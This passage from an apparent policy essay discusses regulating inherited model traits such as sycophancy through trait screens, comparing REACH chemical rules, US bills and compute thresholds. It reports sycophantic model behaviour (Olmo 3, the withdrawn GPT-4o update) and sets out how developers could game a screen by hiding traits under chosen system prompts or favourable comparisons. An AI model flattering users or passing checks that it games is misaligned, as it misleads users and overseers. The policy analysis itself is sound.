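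Model lineages often cross between organizations. For example, the Allen Institute is a non-profit, and its models inherited a good deal from Alibaba's. A rule that covers only the largest spenders could require thorough testing of a widely used teacher model but none of the student model in which a trait had grown. Company-based rules suit the early part of a trait screen, in which a large developer tests its own releases, but someone would still have to check the smaller developers' models that learn from those releases.

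*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, is about the training data itself. Companies that collected email, messages and other text before 2022 have data that newcomers cannot now obtain, because text collected later contains so much model-written material. The large companies whose popular products contaminate the web are therefore often the least affected.

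Existing law does little to help newcomers get access to data that other companies hold. Under EU competition law, a newcomer would have to show that the company holding the data is dominant, that its refusal to share shuts out competitors, and that it has no good reason for refusing. Such cases are slow, and start-ups rarely plan around them. The AI Act's data-quality rules apply to AI developers, not directly to companies that only hold data. Burden and colleagues suggest that a trusted body, perhaps an international organisation, could hold the old datasets, charge for their use and pass some of the money to the main contributors.

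The most valuable old datasets are also the most private. People who wrote emails in 2015 did not agree to have them used to train AI models, and data holders can also cite copyright and trade secrets as reasons not to share. Burden and colleagues suggest federated learning for sensitive data, in which a model trains on the data where it is stored, so nobody receives a copy. The benefit of sharing depends on how serious model collapse proves to be.

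A trait screen would need old text only to train small comparison models, which researchers would not have to release. An archive of public web pages might be enough, so the case for research access is stronger than the case for a general right to commercial training data.

### "No data, no market" and the burden of proof

REACH requires companies to supply safety data on chemicals they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year. Before REACH, regulators had to find the evidence themselves, so they knew little about most of the chemicals already on sale.

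Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances under the rule by 2018, the last deadline for existing chemicals, but much of the data they submitted was poor. That year, German government reviewers reported that about a third of the files they had checked on high-volume chemicals did not meet the legal requirements. The European Chemicals Agency had to check only 5% of files in each tonnage band, and companies could usually keep selling while it asked them for the missing information. The EU raised the minimum to 20% in 2020, and the Commission proposed revoking registrations that did not comply.

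This suggests that makers run tests when the burden is on them, but that the results are reliable only if somebody checks them and penalizes missing data. A trait screen would be at least as easy to pass with misleading results, because a developer could choose a system prompt under which the trait does not appear.

The American bills place the burden of proof on different parties. The MONITOR Act would put it on the developer, who could not release a model without approval. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. The same document lists penalties of up to $10 million a day for violations. Putting the burden on the government is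 fair when it wants to stop a product in an emergency, but it works badly for slow harms because the developer has most of the evidence and little reason to look for more.

For traits, a "no data, no market" rule should cover only the quick tests. Extending it to the ten-generation test would delay large models over traits that would mostly turn out to be harmless.

### Who would run the screen, and what a positive result should trigger

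Only the developer has the earlier versions of its model, the training prompts and a full list of teacher models, so it would have to run most of the tests. An outside organisation should repeat some of them with questions the developer hasn't seen. The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives offers a usable arrangement, in which the government would license independent verification organisations, approve their methods in advance, and revoke a licence if technical change made those methods obsolete. The power to revoke matters for traits because a test for the word "goblin" becomes useless once the tic moves to another word.

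Screening a popular teacher model once would also be cheaper than having every developer that uses it screen its own student model. Those developers could then run a single comparison of the student before and after training, checking only for the traits already on record. REACH has a similar arrangement, under which companies share test results on the same substance.

Disclosure should be enough for a trait that lasts but causes no known harm, such as the goblins. The developer would publish its record of the trait, so that anyone training on the model's outputs could check for it.

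Further testing is the right response when a trait meets some criteria but nobody has measured the others, or when the evidence is as incomplete as it is for Dixit's leaking trait.

Limiting the reuse of a model's outputs as training data is the remedy that best fits inherited traits, and existing AI rules have no close equivalent. It would suit a trait that persists or grows and has at least plausible evidence of harm. The developer could keep selling the model but would have to keep its answers out of the next model's training data, or use them only in ways that don't strengthen the trait. For sycophantic agreement, the second option might mean drawing preferred and rejected answers from a wide range of teacher models.

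Such a limit would be hard to enforce against other companies if the American agencies are right that distillation has continued despite OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use. A developer might also welcome the limit as a way to hinder competitors, by declaring its own outputs unsafe to train on. A regulator should therefore decide when the limit applies, and apply it to the developer's own models first.

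Withdrawal should require evidence that the trait does serious harm at the rate users encounter it, and that retraining has not fixed it. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, but for a model with downloadable weights, the decision has to come before release. The July FRONTIER text counts releasing weights as a "substantial modification" if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and a trait screen could be required at the same point.

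### When a number stops tracking the hazard

Any numerical proxy can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how quickly this happened to training compute. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that its supporters expected to capture the next generation of powerful models. The governor vetoed the bill in September. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which became more capable partly by using more computing power on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

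That threshold failed because the technology changed, without anyone having to cheat. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that companies could exploit ambiguities in how to count operations to keep a model just below the threshold. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded or punished according to it.

A trait screen has the same weaknesses. Olmo 3's sycophancy rate of 31.6% was 2.3 times that of the teacher that wrote its preferred answers. If the developer had named a teacher with a rate of 16% as the comparison, the factor would have been

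31.6 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.98,

just below the illustrative cut-off of 2, though users would have met exactly as much sycophancy. A developer could also train the model on the test questions, or make the trait disappear under the standard system prompt while it remained under others. Fixed comparison models, unpublished questions and several different tests would make this harder. They wouldn't prevent a change in training methods from making the whole screen out of date.

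The alternative is to rely on judgment alone, which failed with the GPT-4o update, when OpenAI had not agreed on a level of sycophancy at which to stop. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Outsiders can also check and criticise a specific number. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law routinely uses proxies, and object only to training compute.

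They even consider a threshold based directly on a dangerous property, such as a robust tendency towards harmful deception. They think this could work once models clearly show such tendencies, but that regulators also have to gather evidence earlier, while people still disagree about which properties are dangerous. A trait screen could provide some of that evidence if crossing a cut-off led to more tests rather than an automatic ban.

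Regulators would also need to be able to raise or lower the cut-offs. The July FRONTIER text allows officials to raise its thresholds for computing power and company size, but not to lower them. That makes sense if computing power is expected to get cheaper, but it would suit traits badly, because researchers may discover that a trait does harm at a lower rate than they thought.
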